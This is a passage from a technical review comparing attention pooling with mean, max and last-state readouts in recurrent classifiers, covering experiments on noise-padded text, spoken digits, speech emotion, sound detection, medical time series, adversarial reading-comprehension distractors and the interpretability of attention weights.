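Wikipedia sentences express little sentiment, but they have topics. When the task is to sort Yahoo answers by topic, a sentence about a football club is evidence for the wrong label. Maini and colleagues drew many random sentences for each input to avoid a bias towards one topic, but each sentence still has a topic.

The losses fit this account. In the first version, with 1,000 training examples and distractors on both sides, mean pooling lost 14.6 points on Yahoo (from 46.1% to 31.5%) and 4.7 on IMDb. Max pooling lost 18.0 points on Yahoo and 8.8 on IMDb. With 25,000 Yahoo examples, the losses shrank to 4.3 points for mean pooling, 3.2 for max pooling and 1.9 for max-attention. The networks evidently learned to tell encyclopaedia prose from the way people write answers online, even where the subjects overlapped. The comparison between Yahoo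 and IMDb is only rough, because Yahoo has ten classes rather than two and lower scores even without distractors.

The last-state readout did best in one arrangement. With 1,000 Yahoo examples and Wikipedia text only after the answer, it scored 45.1%, ahead of max-attention at 39.8%, mean pooling at 34.4%, max pooling at 33.1% and attention at 26.5%. Forgetting probably helped, because the backward LSTM processed the Wikipedia text first and its state had lost much of that text by the end of the answer, while the pooled readouts still included a state for every Wikipedia word.

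The last-state network scored only 19.3% when the text came before the answer, although by symmetry that arrangement should have suited the forward LSTM equally well. Its accuracy was also higher with the text after the review than before it on IMDb (65.7% and 50.3%) and Yelp (39.0% and 31.8%). Zeros may be partly responsible. Maini and colleagues mention in a note on their gradient measurements that shorter sequences in a batch might have zeros on the right. If the forward LSTM read them, they would have separated the evidence from its final state. With 25,000 Yahoo examples, the network scored almost the same in both arrangements (65.7% and 65.4%).

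### Why the last-state readout fails

The gradient measurements suggest that failure to learn is the main cause. Maini and colleagues computed the size of the loss gradient at each hidden state after the networks had trained on their first reviews. In the last-state BiLSTM, the gradient fell to around $10^{-6}$ near the middle of the review. When the forget gates started without the usual bias of 1, the gradient in the middle was about $10^{-10}$ times its size at the ends. In each pooled network, the gradient was nearly the same size at every position.

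More data narrowed the gap between the gradients at the end and in the middle. In the first version, when the last-state network had learned 95% of its training labels, the gradient at the end was 381 times the gradient in the middle with 5,000 ordinary reviews, and 90 times with 20,000. With 20,000 reviews, the network's validation accuracy was 88.1%, slightly above the 87.8% of mean pooling. An uneven gradient does little harm when many reviews contain an opinion near one end.

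Adding Wikipedia text on both sides removes that easy evidence. The nearest word of an average IMDb review is then about 240 steps from either end. If the forget gates start at 0.73, the gradient along the cell is multiplied by about $10^{-33}$ over those steps, which leaves almost no signal for training. Short Yahoo answers average 30 words, so the distance is closer to 30 steps and the gradient is multiplied by about 0.00008. With 25,000 examples, the last-state network reached 36% accuracy on these short answers with Wikipedia text on both sides, compared with 46% without it. On the long answers, it stayed at 14%.

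Maini and colleagues also tested whether overfitting could be the cause. They added two standard forms of regularization, which limit how closely a network can fit its training data, and trained for up to 50 passes instead of 20. Accuracy rose by one or two points for every network, but the last-state BiLSTM still had the same problem. Freezing the word vectors, which left about a quarter as many weights to train, did not change the overall pattern.

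Maini and colleagues also measured which words influenced the predictions. Across the whole input, they replaced five consecutive words at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct class changed. They scaled the changes within each input, so the curves show the relative importance of positions, not the absolute size of the changes.

When the networks were trained on ordinary Yahoo answers, words at the two ends of the input had the most effect on the last-state BiLSTM's output, while position made little difference in the pooled networks. After training with the answer in the middle, the pooled networks clearly responded most to words there, and the last-state BiLSTM did not respond to them. This is stronger evidence of selection than a plot of attention weights, because it measures how the words affect the output.

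For short texts in the middle, the last-state curve had three peaks, one over the real text and one at each end. Maini and colleagues point out that the network still gave considerable importance to Wikipedia words. It had learned to carry evidence from the middle but not to disregard the ends. They also warn that someone could get abusive text past this kind of detector by hiding it in the middle of a long message.

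### When the evidence is a few pronouns

The gender identification task in the first version comes closer to the pure case of sparse evidence. Maini and colleagues took Wikipedia paragraphs about people and changed "he", "she" and similar words to neutral forms everywhere except in one part of each paragraph. The relevant and irrelevant text therefore come from the same source, and the network cannot separate them by style.

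With 1,000 training examples and pronouns left only in the middle, accuracy was 99.8% for max pooling, 99.0% for max-attention, 80.6% for mean pooling, 78.8% for attention and 76.7% for the last-state readout. Max pooling can detect a pronoun that produces a large value in just one coordinate, however many other words there are. Ordinary attention has to use the same 1,000 examples to learn to give pronouns weight. With 5,000 examples, all five readouts were above 99%, so max pooling's advantage was that it needed less data.

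The last-state network did much better here than on padded film reviews, perhaps because the ends of the texts still contained clues such as names and words like "actress".

### A gate that reads ahead

Attention can also act inside the recurrence. Pei, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Attention-Gated Model for Robust Sequence Classification*, proposed a network called TAGM whose state changes at each step in proportion to a single relevance score $a_t$:

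$$h_t = (1-a_t)\,h_{t-1} + a_t\,h'_t$$

Here $h'_t$ is a candidate state that a plain recurrent update computes from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. The final state $h_n$ goes to the classifier.

The update resembles a GRU's, but a single number, $a_t$, gates the whole state. TAGM first runs a small bidirectional RNN over the whole input, then computes $a_t$ from that RNN's states with a logistic function, so it can skip a passage based on what comes later.

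Substituting the update into itself shows how the scores act as weights:

$$h_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[a_t \prod_{j=t+1}^{n} (1-a_j)\right] h'_t \;+\; \prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-a_j)\,h_0$$

The coefficients sum to 1, as in attention pooling, but later steps get more weight for the same score. If two steps both score 0.9 and all others score 0, the later candidate has a coefficient of 0.9 and the earlier one 0.09. The earlier step can still contribute through the later candidate, which depends on the previous state. Irrelevant steps need scores very close to zero to preserve the weight of earlier evidence. If 100 noise steps follow the evidence, its coefficient falls to 37% of its original value when each scores 0.01, and to 90% when each scores 0.001.

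### Spoken digits in white noise

Pei and colleagues tested TAGM on 8,800 recordings of Arabic digits by 88 speakers, with different speakers in the training and test sets. They added white noise of random length before and after each digit so that the networks could not learn to rely on the middle of each recording. In the table, HCRF and HULM are older graphical models for sequences. The weighted-input network weights the raw inputs by TAGM's relevance scores and passes their sum to a feed-forward network.

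| Model | Clean recordings | With white noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 94.95% | 10.95% |
| HULM | 95.32% | 88.27% |
| HCRF | 96.32% | 90.41% |
| Feed-forward network | – | 65.50% |
| Weighted-input network | – | 85.59% |
| LSTM | – | 95.91% |
| GRU | – | 97.05% |
| TAGM | – | 97.64% |
| BiLSTM | – | 97.45% |
| Two-way GRU | – | 97.68% |
| Two-way TAGM | – | 97.91% |

On noisy recordings, the plain RNN's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. The LSTM and GRU, which have no attention, scored higher on these recordings than the plain RNN did on clean ones. Gates therefore account for most of the improvement over the plain RNN. TAGM correctly classified 13 more of the 2,200 test recordings than the GRU did. A two-way GRU slightly beat the ordinary TAGM, so part of TAGM's small advantage may come from reading in both directions.

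Attention made a large difference only in models without gates. The weighted-input network beat the plain feed-forward network by 20 points, although it also had an additional bidirectional RNN to compute the attention scores. It was still 10 points behind the LSTM, probably because a weighted sum of raw inputs loses the order of the sounds.

TAGM had a clearer lead over the LSTM and GRU when the training set was smaller, in tests with as few as 1,100 recordings. Pei and colleagues attribute this to TAGM having fewer weights to learn, about 47,000 compared with 61,000 for the GRU and 81,000 for the LSTM. If they are right, the benefit comes more from a simpler gate than from better selection.

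The LSTM's success contrasts with its failure on noise-padded CIFAR-10, probably because a recording of a single spoken digit is a much shorter input.

### Sentences and home videos

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank consists of single sentences from film reviews, and Pei and colleagues added no distractors to it. With labels only for whole sentences, TAGM classified 86.2% correctly as positive or negative, compared with 85.9% for the LSTM, 85.4% for the GRU and 83.9% for the plain RNN. Its lead over the LSTM is about five of the 1,821 test sentences. With five classes, TAGM scored 48.0% and the LSTM 47.2%. DAN, which averages word vectors and has no recurrence, scored 85.7% with two classes and 46.9% with five. A single sentence contains little irrelevant material, so attention has little room to improve accuracy.

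Training with labels for individual phrases raised TAGM's accuracy to 87.6% on the two-class task and 50.1% on the five-class task. One network beat it on two classes with 88.1%, and another beat it on five with 50.6%. TAGM came first only when Pei and colleagues added the two scores together.

TAGM had a much larger advantage over other recurrent networks on video. The Columbia Consumer Video collection has 9,317 unedited YouTube clips, which average 80 seconds and contain many stretches unrelated to their labels, such as "biking" or "birthday". TAGM's mean average precision, which would be 1 if every category's own videos ranked above all others, was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the GRU, 0.55 for the LSTM and 0.45 for the plain RNN.

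These distractors were part of the original material, unlike the white noise, so this is better evidence that the relevance scores help. But the LSTM and GRU in this comparison read in one direction only, and Pei and colleagues did not include an LSTM with mean pooling. Two-way versions had nearly closed the gap on digits, so the gain of seven or eight points here could come from the scores, from access to later frames or from both.

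A system without recurrence did better than all of them, scoring 0.67. It used support vector machines, a standard classifier from before deep learning, on a summary of the same image features that ignores the order of frames. Pei and colleagues note that it trained a separate classifier for each of the 20 categories, while TAGM handled all 20 in one network, so the systems differed in more than their treatment of time. Even so, TAGM, a recurrent network with learned relevance scores, did not beat a simple baseline on the task where irrelevant material was most natural.

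### How hard were the distractors?

A gate can learn to recognize white noise from a single frame. Encyclopaedia sentences are harder to detect, but they differ from film reviews in vocabulary and tone, and the networks were trained on the same kind of filler they were tested on. A network could therefore do well in the second Wikipedia experiment by learning to tell reviews from encyclopaedia articles, without learning which parts of a review express an opinion about the film.

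The placement of the original text also made the task easier. Within each experiment, Maini and colleagues always put it in the same part of the input, in one unbroken block. Everyday reviews mix relevant and irrelevant sentences throughout. The digit experiment used random lengths of noise, so the model couldn't rely on a fixed position, but each digit was still a single block.

A stricter test would insert sentences expressing the opposite opinion, taken from reviews of other films, at random places. Style and position would then be of little use for identifying the distractors. Max-attention might lose its advantage in this test, because a strong word such as "dreadful" would help form the query whichever film it described.

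## Does attention help when real speech and documents contain irrelevant parts?

On natural speech and documents, replacing mean pooling with learned attention usually changes the score by less than two points, and sometimes lowers it. Most of the larger gains come from experiments that also changed another part of the classifier. Shen and Lee argued that attention helps by highlighting the important parts of a long input, but they found both a large gain and a clear loss.

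### Dialogue acts and key terms

Shen and Lee sorted utterances from telephone conversations into 43 categories by what the speaker was doing, such as making an offer. The utterances averaged about eight words. They also predicted the key terms that users had attached to posts on Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. The posts averaged about 120 words, and the network ranked 1,000 candidate terms for each one.

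Their attention model uses the LSTM only to set the weights. It compares the LSTM's final output $h_n$ with the vector $v_t$ of each input word, and the classifier receives a weighted average of the word vectors:

$$e_t = \cos(h_n, v_t), \qquad s = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t v_t$$

They turned the scores into weights with either softmax or a flatter rule, $\alpha_t = \sigma(e_t)/\sum_j \sigma(e_j)$, which replaces the exponential with the logistic function.

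On single utterances, the plain LSTM classified 69.7% correctly, softmax attention 69.9% and sigmoid attention 70.4%. With the three previous utterances added to the input, the plain LSTM classified 71.7% correctly, softmax attention 69.8% and sigmoid attention 72.6%. On key terms, mean average precision was 43.1% for the LSTM, 39.3% with softmax attention and 50.5% with sigmoid attention.

Shen and Lee explain the difference by saying that softmax concentrates on the single most relevant word and neglects the other relevant ones. That doesn't fit their equations as printed. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so softmax can give one word at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a 120-word post, the largest possible weight is

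$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 119\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.06$$

and even this requires every other word vector to point in exactly the opposite direction. In an eight-word utterance the limit is 51%, so strong focus is possible there, but softmax did no harm on single utterances. If the code multiplied the cosines by a large constant, their explanation could still be right.

The sigmoid rule gives even flatter weights. No word can get more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another, so the result is close to a plain average of the word vectors. The gain of 7.4 points on key terms may therefore come mostly from giving the classifier direct access to the words. A post about Python probably contains the word "Python", and an average of word vectors preserves some trace of it without relying on the network's memory. A network without recurrence that received only word counts scored 33.1%, which counts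 against this explanation. But that network differed from the attention model in other ways, and Shen and Lee did not test an unweighted average of the same word vectors.

They also say that attention is especially helpful with longer input. On dialogue acts, adding the earlier utterances increased sigmoid attention's advantage over the LSTM from 0.7 points to 0.9, a difference of about nine utterances in a test set of 4,514. Softmax attention went from 0.2 points above the LSTM to 1.9 below it. The earlier utterances also helped the plain LSTM, so this was not a test of irrelevant content. Key-term extraction had longer inputs, but its labels, data and scoring also differed.

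### Long documents

The hierarchical attention network of Yang and colleagues beat its own mean-pooled and max-pooled versions on all six collections, but much of its lead over earlier systems did not come from attention. On IMDb reviews, it scored 4.1 points above the best earlier system but only 1.6 points above its mean-pooled version. On Yahoo answers, the corresponding leads were 4.6 and 0.6 points.

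The mean-pooled and attention versions differ only in the attention layers, which add about 20,000 weights, based on the layer sizes Yang and colleagues give. The recurrent layers contain about 120,000 weights, and the word vectors contain far more. The IMDb test set has about 35,000 reviews, so a gain of 1.6 points means about 560 more correct ratings. That is too many to attribute to the choice of test reviews, though Yang and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

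### Emotion in speech

A speech recording usually has one emotion label for the whole utterance, while the network processes about 100 slices per second. Many of those slices are silence, and often only a few words carry the emotion, so the task should be well suited to attention.

In *Automatic Speech Emotion Recognition Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Local Attention*, Mirsamadi, Barsoum and Zhang (2017) compared three readouts on a BiLSTM, namely the last state, mean pooling, and attention with a single learned query vector. They used IEMOCAP, a collection of recorded scenes between pairs of actors, and trained on four sessions to classify four emotions in the fifth. They measured recall, the share of each emotion's examples that the network identified, and averaged it over the four emotions. With hand-designed sound features, average recall was 54.9% for the last state, 57.2% for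 mean pooling and 58.8% for attention. When the network learned its features from the sound spectrum, the figures were 49.7%, 55.3% and 56.3%.

So mean pooling improved on the last state by more than attention improved on mean pooling. Mirsamadi and colleagues suggest that averaging works well here because the IEMOCAP clips are short and carefully cut, and the intended emotion dominates each one. The size of attention's gain is uncertain. Measured by overall accuracy instead of average recall, it was 0.8 points with the hand-designed features and 4.9 with the learned ones. The test session also had only two speakers.

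Recordings of two people are a harder case. For *Dyadic Speech-based Affect Recognition using DAMI-P2C Parent-child Multimodal Interaction Dataset* (2020), Chen, Picard and colleagues recorded 34 families as a parent and a young child read stories together. A network with two bidirectional GRU layers predicted how aroused and how positive each person was in each five-second fragment, so the parent's speech was a distractor when the target was the child.

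For the child's arousal, the correlation between predictions and human ratings was 53.0% with mean pooling and 54.7% with attention. For the parent's arousal, the best scores were 53.6% with mean pooling and 53.8% with attention. Chen and colleagues think attention helped less for the parent because parents did most of the talking. An average over the fragment already reflects the parent, while the child may speak for only a small part of it.

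This explanation fits the dilution theory, but the other results are less consistent. Chen and colleagues tested two forms of attention, one scoring the recurrent states and one scoring the output of an earlier layer. They trained each under two settings of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Across the four prediction tasks, attention beat mean pooling under the same dropout setting in only eight of 16 comparisons. Attention over the recurrent states improved both arousal scores but lowered both scores for positive feeling, by 1.2 to 2.3 points.

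Their significance tests treat all 16,593 fragments as independent. Fragments from the same family resemble one another, so the tests probably make small differences look more certain than they are.

Studies whose baseline classifies from the recurrent network's last state also report mixed results. Zhang, Wu and Schuller (2019), in *Attention-Augmented End-to-End Multi-Task Learning for Emotion Prediction from Speech*, added attention to a GRU encoder and tested it on IEMOCAP. When each network learned one task, attention raised test recall by 0.3 points for arousal, 0.6 for valence (how positive the speech was) and 1.5 for dominance. When one network learned all three tasks, attention raised recall by 4.5 points for arousal and 0.4 for valence but lowered it by 2.3 for dominance.

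Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Speech Emotion Classification Using Attention-Based LSTM*, report gains of 11.1 points on one collection of emotional speech, about 5 on another and 2 on a third. Their baseline also used the last state, and they point out that recordings are mostly silent at the end, which particularly hurts that readout. Their full model applied attention to both timesteps and features and doubled the size of the next layer. They also compared each model's highest recall on the test set, which overstates the performance of a model whose scores fluctuate.

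They also tried attention over time alone, using a full matrix of learned weights instead of Mirsamadi and colleagues' single vector. The vector did better on the two smaller collections and the matrix on the third, which had about six times as much data, so the more flexible way of scoring timesteps evidently needs more examples.

Attention doesn't always make up for a shortage of training data. In *An Ensemble Framework of Voice-Based Emotion Recognition System*, Tao, Liu and Zhao (2018) used 4.4 hours of training audio to classify clips from Chinese films and television programmes, many with background noise, long pauses or no words at all. A recurrent network with attention pooling reached an average F-score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 23.2% over eight emotions, while a feed-forward network that received one set of summary statistics per clip reached 32.4%. Both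 networks also learned to identify the speaker and the speaker's gender. Tao and colleagues attribute the recurrent network's result to the lack of data, but they did not test it with mean pooling.

More recent speech systems use pretrained transformers to produce the vectors, but they still need a readout. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition Through Attentive Pooling* (Leygue, Sabourin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine readouts on natural speech from podcasts, using the audio and a transcript. The average F-score on the development set was 35.6% for mean pooling and 39.1% for the best form of attention. Two of the six attention settings scored below mean pooling, including the one with the most queries.

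The best setting returned weighted standard deviations as well as weighted means, so a fairer baseline is the unweighted mean and standard deviation, which scored 36.2%. The simplest attention version with the same two statistics scored 38.8%, a gain of 2.6 points. The gain may be smaller on new recordings because Leygue and colleagues chose among models on this development set, and they did not run mean pooling on the test set.

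### Short sounds in long recordings

Unlike most emotional speech, a gunshot in a café recording has a clear boundary between relevant and irrelevant steps. Kao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Pooling Methods on LSTM Models*, mixed gunshots, breaking glass and crying babies into 30-second background recordings. The sounds averaged less than two seconds, so on average under 7% of the 3,000 steps were relevant. A one-way LSTM had to decide whether the target sound was present.

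One study tested nine readouts. Four combined the hidden states before making a prediction, and five combined predictions made at every step. Taking the maximum prediction worked best, with an average accuracy of 91.0% over the three sounds. Max pooling of the hidden states reached 90.1%, and the better form of attention, which weighted the predictions, reached 89.4%. Tripling the training data or adding a second LSTM layer did not improve the best result.

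Kao and colleagues then made about 1.76 million test clips with the sound starting at different seconds. With the last-state readout, the LSTM missed crying babies and gunshots more often when they came early in the clip, as expected if it forgets earlier input. The position of the sound made little difference to the four most accurate readouts. The main exception was a gunshot at the very start, which they think the network missed because some of those clips contained no sudden jump in loudness.

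Averaging the predictions had the opposite weakness to the last state. Suppose the prediction is 0 until the sound starts and stays at 1 afterwards, because the LSTM remembers what it heard. If the sound starts at second $t$, the average prediction is

$$\frac{30 - t}{30}$$

which exceeds the decision threshold of 0.5 only if $t$ is less than 15. Kao and colleagues found just this pattern: detection fell quickly for sounds in the second half of the clip. Good memory therefore made averaging depend on when the sound occurred.

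A BiLSTM is less sensitive to a sound's position because its backward half carries evidence of a late sound to earlier steps. For crying babies, the lowest detection rate across positions and training runs rose from 10% to 50% with averaged predictions, to 25% with averaged hidden states, and to 35% with attention over hidden states. Attention alone had not removed the sensitivity to position, although every hidden state had a direct path to the output.

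Max pooling does not always work best for sounds. Kao and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study in which the target sound could fill an entire ten-second clip. In that study, averaging the predictions was the best of five readouts and taking the maximum was the worst. Kao and colleagues suggest that averaging suits sounds that last for much of the recording because it is less sensitive to stray high predictions.

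A weighting rule can also help without any training. Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan (2026), in *Temporal Pooling Strategies for Training-Free Anomalous Sound Detection with Self-Supervised Audio Embeddings*, looked for signs of faults in recordings of machines, using fixed pretrained encoders. Their rule measures how far each step's vector lies from the recording's average and divides by the largest such distance. The result, $\hat{d}_t$, lies between 0 and 1, and the weight is

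$$\alpha_t = \frac{(1 + \hat{d}_t)^{\gamma}}{\sum_j (1 + \hat{d}_j)^{\gamma}}$$

where a larger $\gamma$ favours unusual steps more strongly. This and related rules beat mean pooling on five collections. The rule works because a brief fault differs from the steady hum around it. It would be a poor guide to a film review, where the most unusual sentence may be a description of the car park.

### Medical and other time series

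In medical recordings, the gain from attention can be smaller than the variation between training runs. In *Medical Time Series Classification with Hierarchical Attention-based Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2019), Lin, Xu and colleagues tried to diagnose myotonic dystrophy, a disease in which muscles relax slowly after contracting. Each of the 55 participants squeezed a device and let go, producing a recording of 750 force readings in which the relevant part is the release.

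An LSTM classified 92.4% of the recordings correctly without attention and 93.6% with it. A BiLSTM classified 93.3% correctly without attention and 94.0% with it. The standard deviations were between 1.6 and 2.5 points, and all four networks had an F1 score of 0.94. The LSTM read ten values at a time, so it had to retain information over only 75 steps. The release also comes after the squeeze. Neither the number of steps nor the order of these events makes the task hard for a network without attention.

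*Predicting Blastocyst Formation in IVF* (2026) reports a larger gain on time-lapse images of embryos, from 93.9% for an LSTM to 96.4% with attention. The attention is an extra layer with several sets of weights that lets the frames exchange information. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from selecting frames and how much from the larger network.

*Continuous Temporal Representations of Event-Based Signals via Interference-Based Wave Modeling* (2026) classifies electrical signals from muscles. A layer of attention among the timesteps improved accuracy when mean and max pooling followed it, but attention pooling reduced accuracy. The paper's explanation is that useful information is spread across the whole recording, in which case favouring a few timesteps discards evidence.

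### Which gains come from attention?

The table compares attention with the baseline closest to it in each experiment. The scores use different measures, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

| Source | Task | Input length | Baseline | Attention | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Film ratings | 326 words | Mean: 47.8% | 49.4% | +1.6 |
| Mirsamadi and colleagues | Emotion, hand-designed features | One utterance | Mean: 57.2% | 58.8% | +1.6 |
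| Chen and colleagues | Child's arousal | 5 seconds | Mean: 53.0% | 54.7% | +1.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Child's positive feeling | 5 seconds | Mean: 21.4% | 19.5% | −1.9 |
| Leygue and colleagues | Emotion in podcasts | One utterance | Mean and deviation: 36.2% | 38.8% | +2.6 |
| Kao and colleagues | Brief sounds | 30 seconds | Maximum prediction: 91.0% | 89.4% | −1.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | Handgrip | 750 readings | LSTM without attention: 92.4% | 93.6% | +1.2 |
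| Shen and Lee | Key terms, softmax | 120 words | Last state: 43.1% | 39.3% | −3.8 |
| Shen and Lee | Key terms, sigmoid | 120 words | Last state: 43.1% | 50.5% | +7.4 |

The comparisons by Mirsamadi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of learned weights, because attention adds only one vector to an otherwise unchanged network. Yang and colleagues and Leygue and colleagues also use the same encoder with and without attention, but their attention adds a small scoring layer. Comparisons with a last-state readout, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, can't separate the effect of the learned weights from that of the direct path to the output. Shen and Lee change the classifier's input from a recurrent state to an average of word vectors, which may be why their differences are the largest in the table.

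### Does the gain grow with length?

If attention helps by ignoring irrelevant steps, its advantage should be larger on longer inputs that contain more of them. Yang and colleagues' results on six datasets roughly fit this. Attention beat mean pooling by 1.6 points on IMDb reviews, which average 326 words, and by 1.1 or 1.2 points on three sets of Yelp reviews, which average about 150. It won by 0.6 points on Yahoo answers, which average 108 words, and by 0.7 on Amazon reviews, which average 92. But the IMDb task also has ten possible ratings and the lowest accuracy, which leaves more room for improvement.

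*BiTA* (2026) compares sequence lengths within a single task, predicting security alerts from the messages that computers exchange. It tests a bidirectional GRU with and without an added transformer, grouping the test cases by number of messages. The two versions performed about equally on cases with up to five messages. The transformer's advantage was largest, and statistically significant, above 20 messages. This supports the idea that attention helps on longer sequences, but the transformer changes the encoder as well as the weighting. Longer message histories may also contain more relevant events, so the result can't show that the network gained by ignoring irrelevant ones.

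## When does attention select the wrong parts, and do its weights show it?

Attention can select the wrong parts of an input because a distractor resembles evidence, because the model learned a shortcut in training, or because it uses one query for many labels. The weights often don't show the mistake. In a BiLSTM, the state at each word also reflects the words around it, so a network can give a word almost no weight and still base its answer on that word.

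### Distractors that resemble evidence

The best-known test of misleading text is in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). It used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a stretch of the paragraph, and added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, a strong system answered "Jeff Dean".

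To build such a sentence, a program replaces some of the question's words with antonyms or similar names and numbers, generates a fake answer of the right type, and combines the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that answers the original question. If several versions remain, the test uses the one that lowers the system's score most.

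Jia and Liang added a sentence to each passage and scored answers to 1,000 questions by F1, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. Among recurrent networks with attention, Match-LSTM fell from 71.4% to 27.3% and BiDAF from 75.5% to 34.3%. The average over sixteen systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When the added sentence was instead chosen at random from the approved sentences, Match-LSTM still fell to 39.0% and BiDAF to 45.7%, while human readers fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. When the added sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four main systems took their answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time.

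These networks compare the paragraph with the question, so a sentence that repeats most of the question's words scores high. Long questions were the most vulnerable, because changing one word leaves many others to match. Attention is not the only cause, though. A logistic regression baseline with neither attention nor recurrence fell from 50.4% to 23.2%, losing about the same share of its score as BiDAF. Matching words without checking their meaning is therefore a more general weakness.

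Training on misleading sentences can help, but the improvement may not carry over to different ones. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with added misleading sentences, and its test score rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of invented answers, the retrained network scored only 39.2%, compared with 34.3% without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain names.

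Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, fixed this by placing the sentences in random positions and drawing the invented answers from the whole training set. Their network was a stronger version of BiDAF, and a fifth of its training examples contained distractors.

| Distractors in training | Ordinary paragraphs | Distractor at the end | Distractor at the start, new invented answers |
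|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 42.5% | 42.0% |
| Always at the end | 83.8% | 79.6% | 46.9% |
| Varied position and answers | 83.5% | 77.0% | 77.1% |

Variety lowered the score on ordinary paragraphs by about one point. Marking in the input which words had synonyms or antonyms in the other text recovered most of that point and raised the score on distractors at the end to 78.9%. Without distractors in training, the same information raised that score only from 42.5% to 44.6%, so the network also needed training examples in which the information was useful.

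Classifiers with fixed labels have the same problem. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which doesn't change the meaning but introduces "not", a common sign of contradiction. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that such strong negation words mislead transformers, while adding "and true is true" five times to the first sentence barely affects them. Whether the added text resembles evidence seems to matter more here than its length, although the difference could also come from adding the text to different sentences.

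### Shortcuts under label-only training

The training loss for attention pooling depends on the predicted label and contains no term for which words receive weight. All weightings that lead to the right labels are therefore equally good by this loss, including those that merely encode the label.

Suppose every review contains two meaningless tokens, A and B, with different vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$. If the scoring layer has access to the whole review, it can compute the sentiment and then put all the weight on A when the review is positive and on B when it is negative. The weighted average is then $v_A$ for positive reviews and $v_B$ for negative ones, and the final layer only has to distinguish the two. The network classifies the reviews correctly, but a heatmap of its attention weights highlights tokens that carry no evidence of sentiment.

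Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, produced this behaviour on IMDb reviews. They computed the query from the whole text but restricted attention to the first five words and four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". In positive reviews, 68% of the weight went to "A", while in negative ones, 93% went to "B", "C" and "D" together. The pattern recurred across training runs, probably because the word vector for "A" happens to lie slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three lie closer to "bad".

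The design encouraged the shortcut because the first five words of a review rarely contain its verdict. In an ordinary BiLSTM, attention can reach every word, so encoding the label in the attention weights is less useful. It is still possible, though, because the states that attention scores already reflect much of the text. To prevent this, Bai and colleagues first train the final layers with random attention weights, which can't encode the label, then freeze those layers and train only the attention.

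### One query for many labels

A single learned query ranks the words of a text the same way for every label. This is reasonable for sentiment, where both labels depend on opinion words, but less clearly suited to documents with several topics. For example, in a law on fishing quotas and import duties, the clauses on fishing are distractors for the customs label. A model can instead learn a separate query for each label, so that each label has its own attention weights and weighted average.

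Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Multi-Label Text Classification on EU Legislation*, compared the two designs, one shared query and one query per label, on 57,000 legal documents. The documents average 727 words and about five labels each, out of 4,271 possible labels. With a two-way GRU as the encoder, F1 over all labels was 68.9% with the shared query and 69.8% with a query per label. Using a query per label also raised a measure of how many correct labels appear among the top five, from 63.1% to 66.2% for labels with fewer than 50 training documents, but by only 0.6 points for frequent labels.

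Sharing one query across thousands of labels did surprisingly little harm. The encoder mattered more. With a query per label, replacing a convolutional encoder with the GRU raised F1 by 5.6 points. A shared query can work because the final layer has separate weights for each label, and the attention-weighted average can keep evidence for different topics in different coordinates.

Chalkidis and colleagues also removed about half of each document, leaving only the title and the background references. Development-set F1 was 70.1% with the shortened documents and 70.2% with the full ones. The main body alone scored 59.0%, so it contained relevant information, but including it neither helped this network much nor reduced its accuracy.

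### Why weight on a step is not weight on a word

A low attention weight on a word doesn't show that the network ignored it, although many papers present heatmaps of the weights as evidence of this. The weights apply to hidden states, which can carry information from other words. In "the acting was dreadful.", the forward state at the full stop and the backward state at "the" can both contain the effect of "dreadful". If a heatmap shades the full stop instead of "dreadful", the network may still have used "dreadful".

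Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that punctuation received 28.6% of an LSTM's attention on Yelp reviews, although it made up only 11.0% of the tokens. They suggest that the hidden states summarize the context instead of representing single words. If so, putting weight on a full stop may be reasonable, and only the heatmap of those weights is misleading.

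States that share much of their content also make the weights matter less. Write each state as a common part $m$ plus its own part, $h_t = m + d_t$. Because the weights sum to 1,

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t (m + d_t) = m + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t d_t$$

The common part reaches the classifier whatever the weights are, so if $m$ already contains the review's sentiment, shuffling the weights will change the prediction very little.

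Mohankumar and colleagues measured the overlap as the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text. For an LSTM on IMDb, it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random directions. A cosine of 0.69 means an angle of about 46 degrees, so the states overlap considerably but are far from identical.

They then added a penalty on this overlap to the training loss. On Yelp, punctuation's share of the attention fell to 3.1%, while accuracy dropped only from 95.6% to 95.4%. The ranking by weight also became more informative. When they deleted states in order of weight, from highest to lowest, the penalized network changed its answer much sooner than the ordinary LSTM, which often kept its original answer until a large fraction of the states had been deleted.

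### Do different weights give the same answer?

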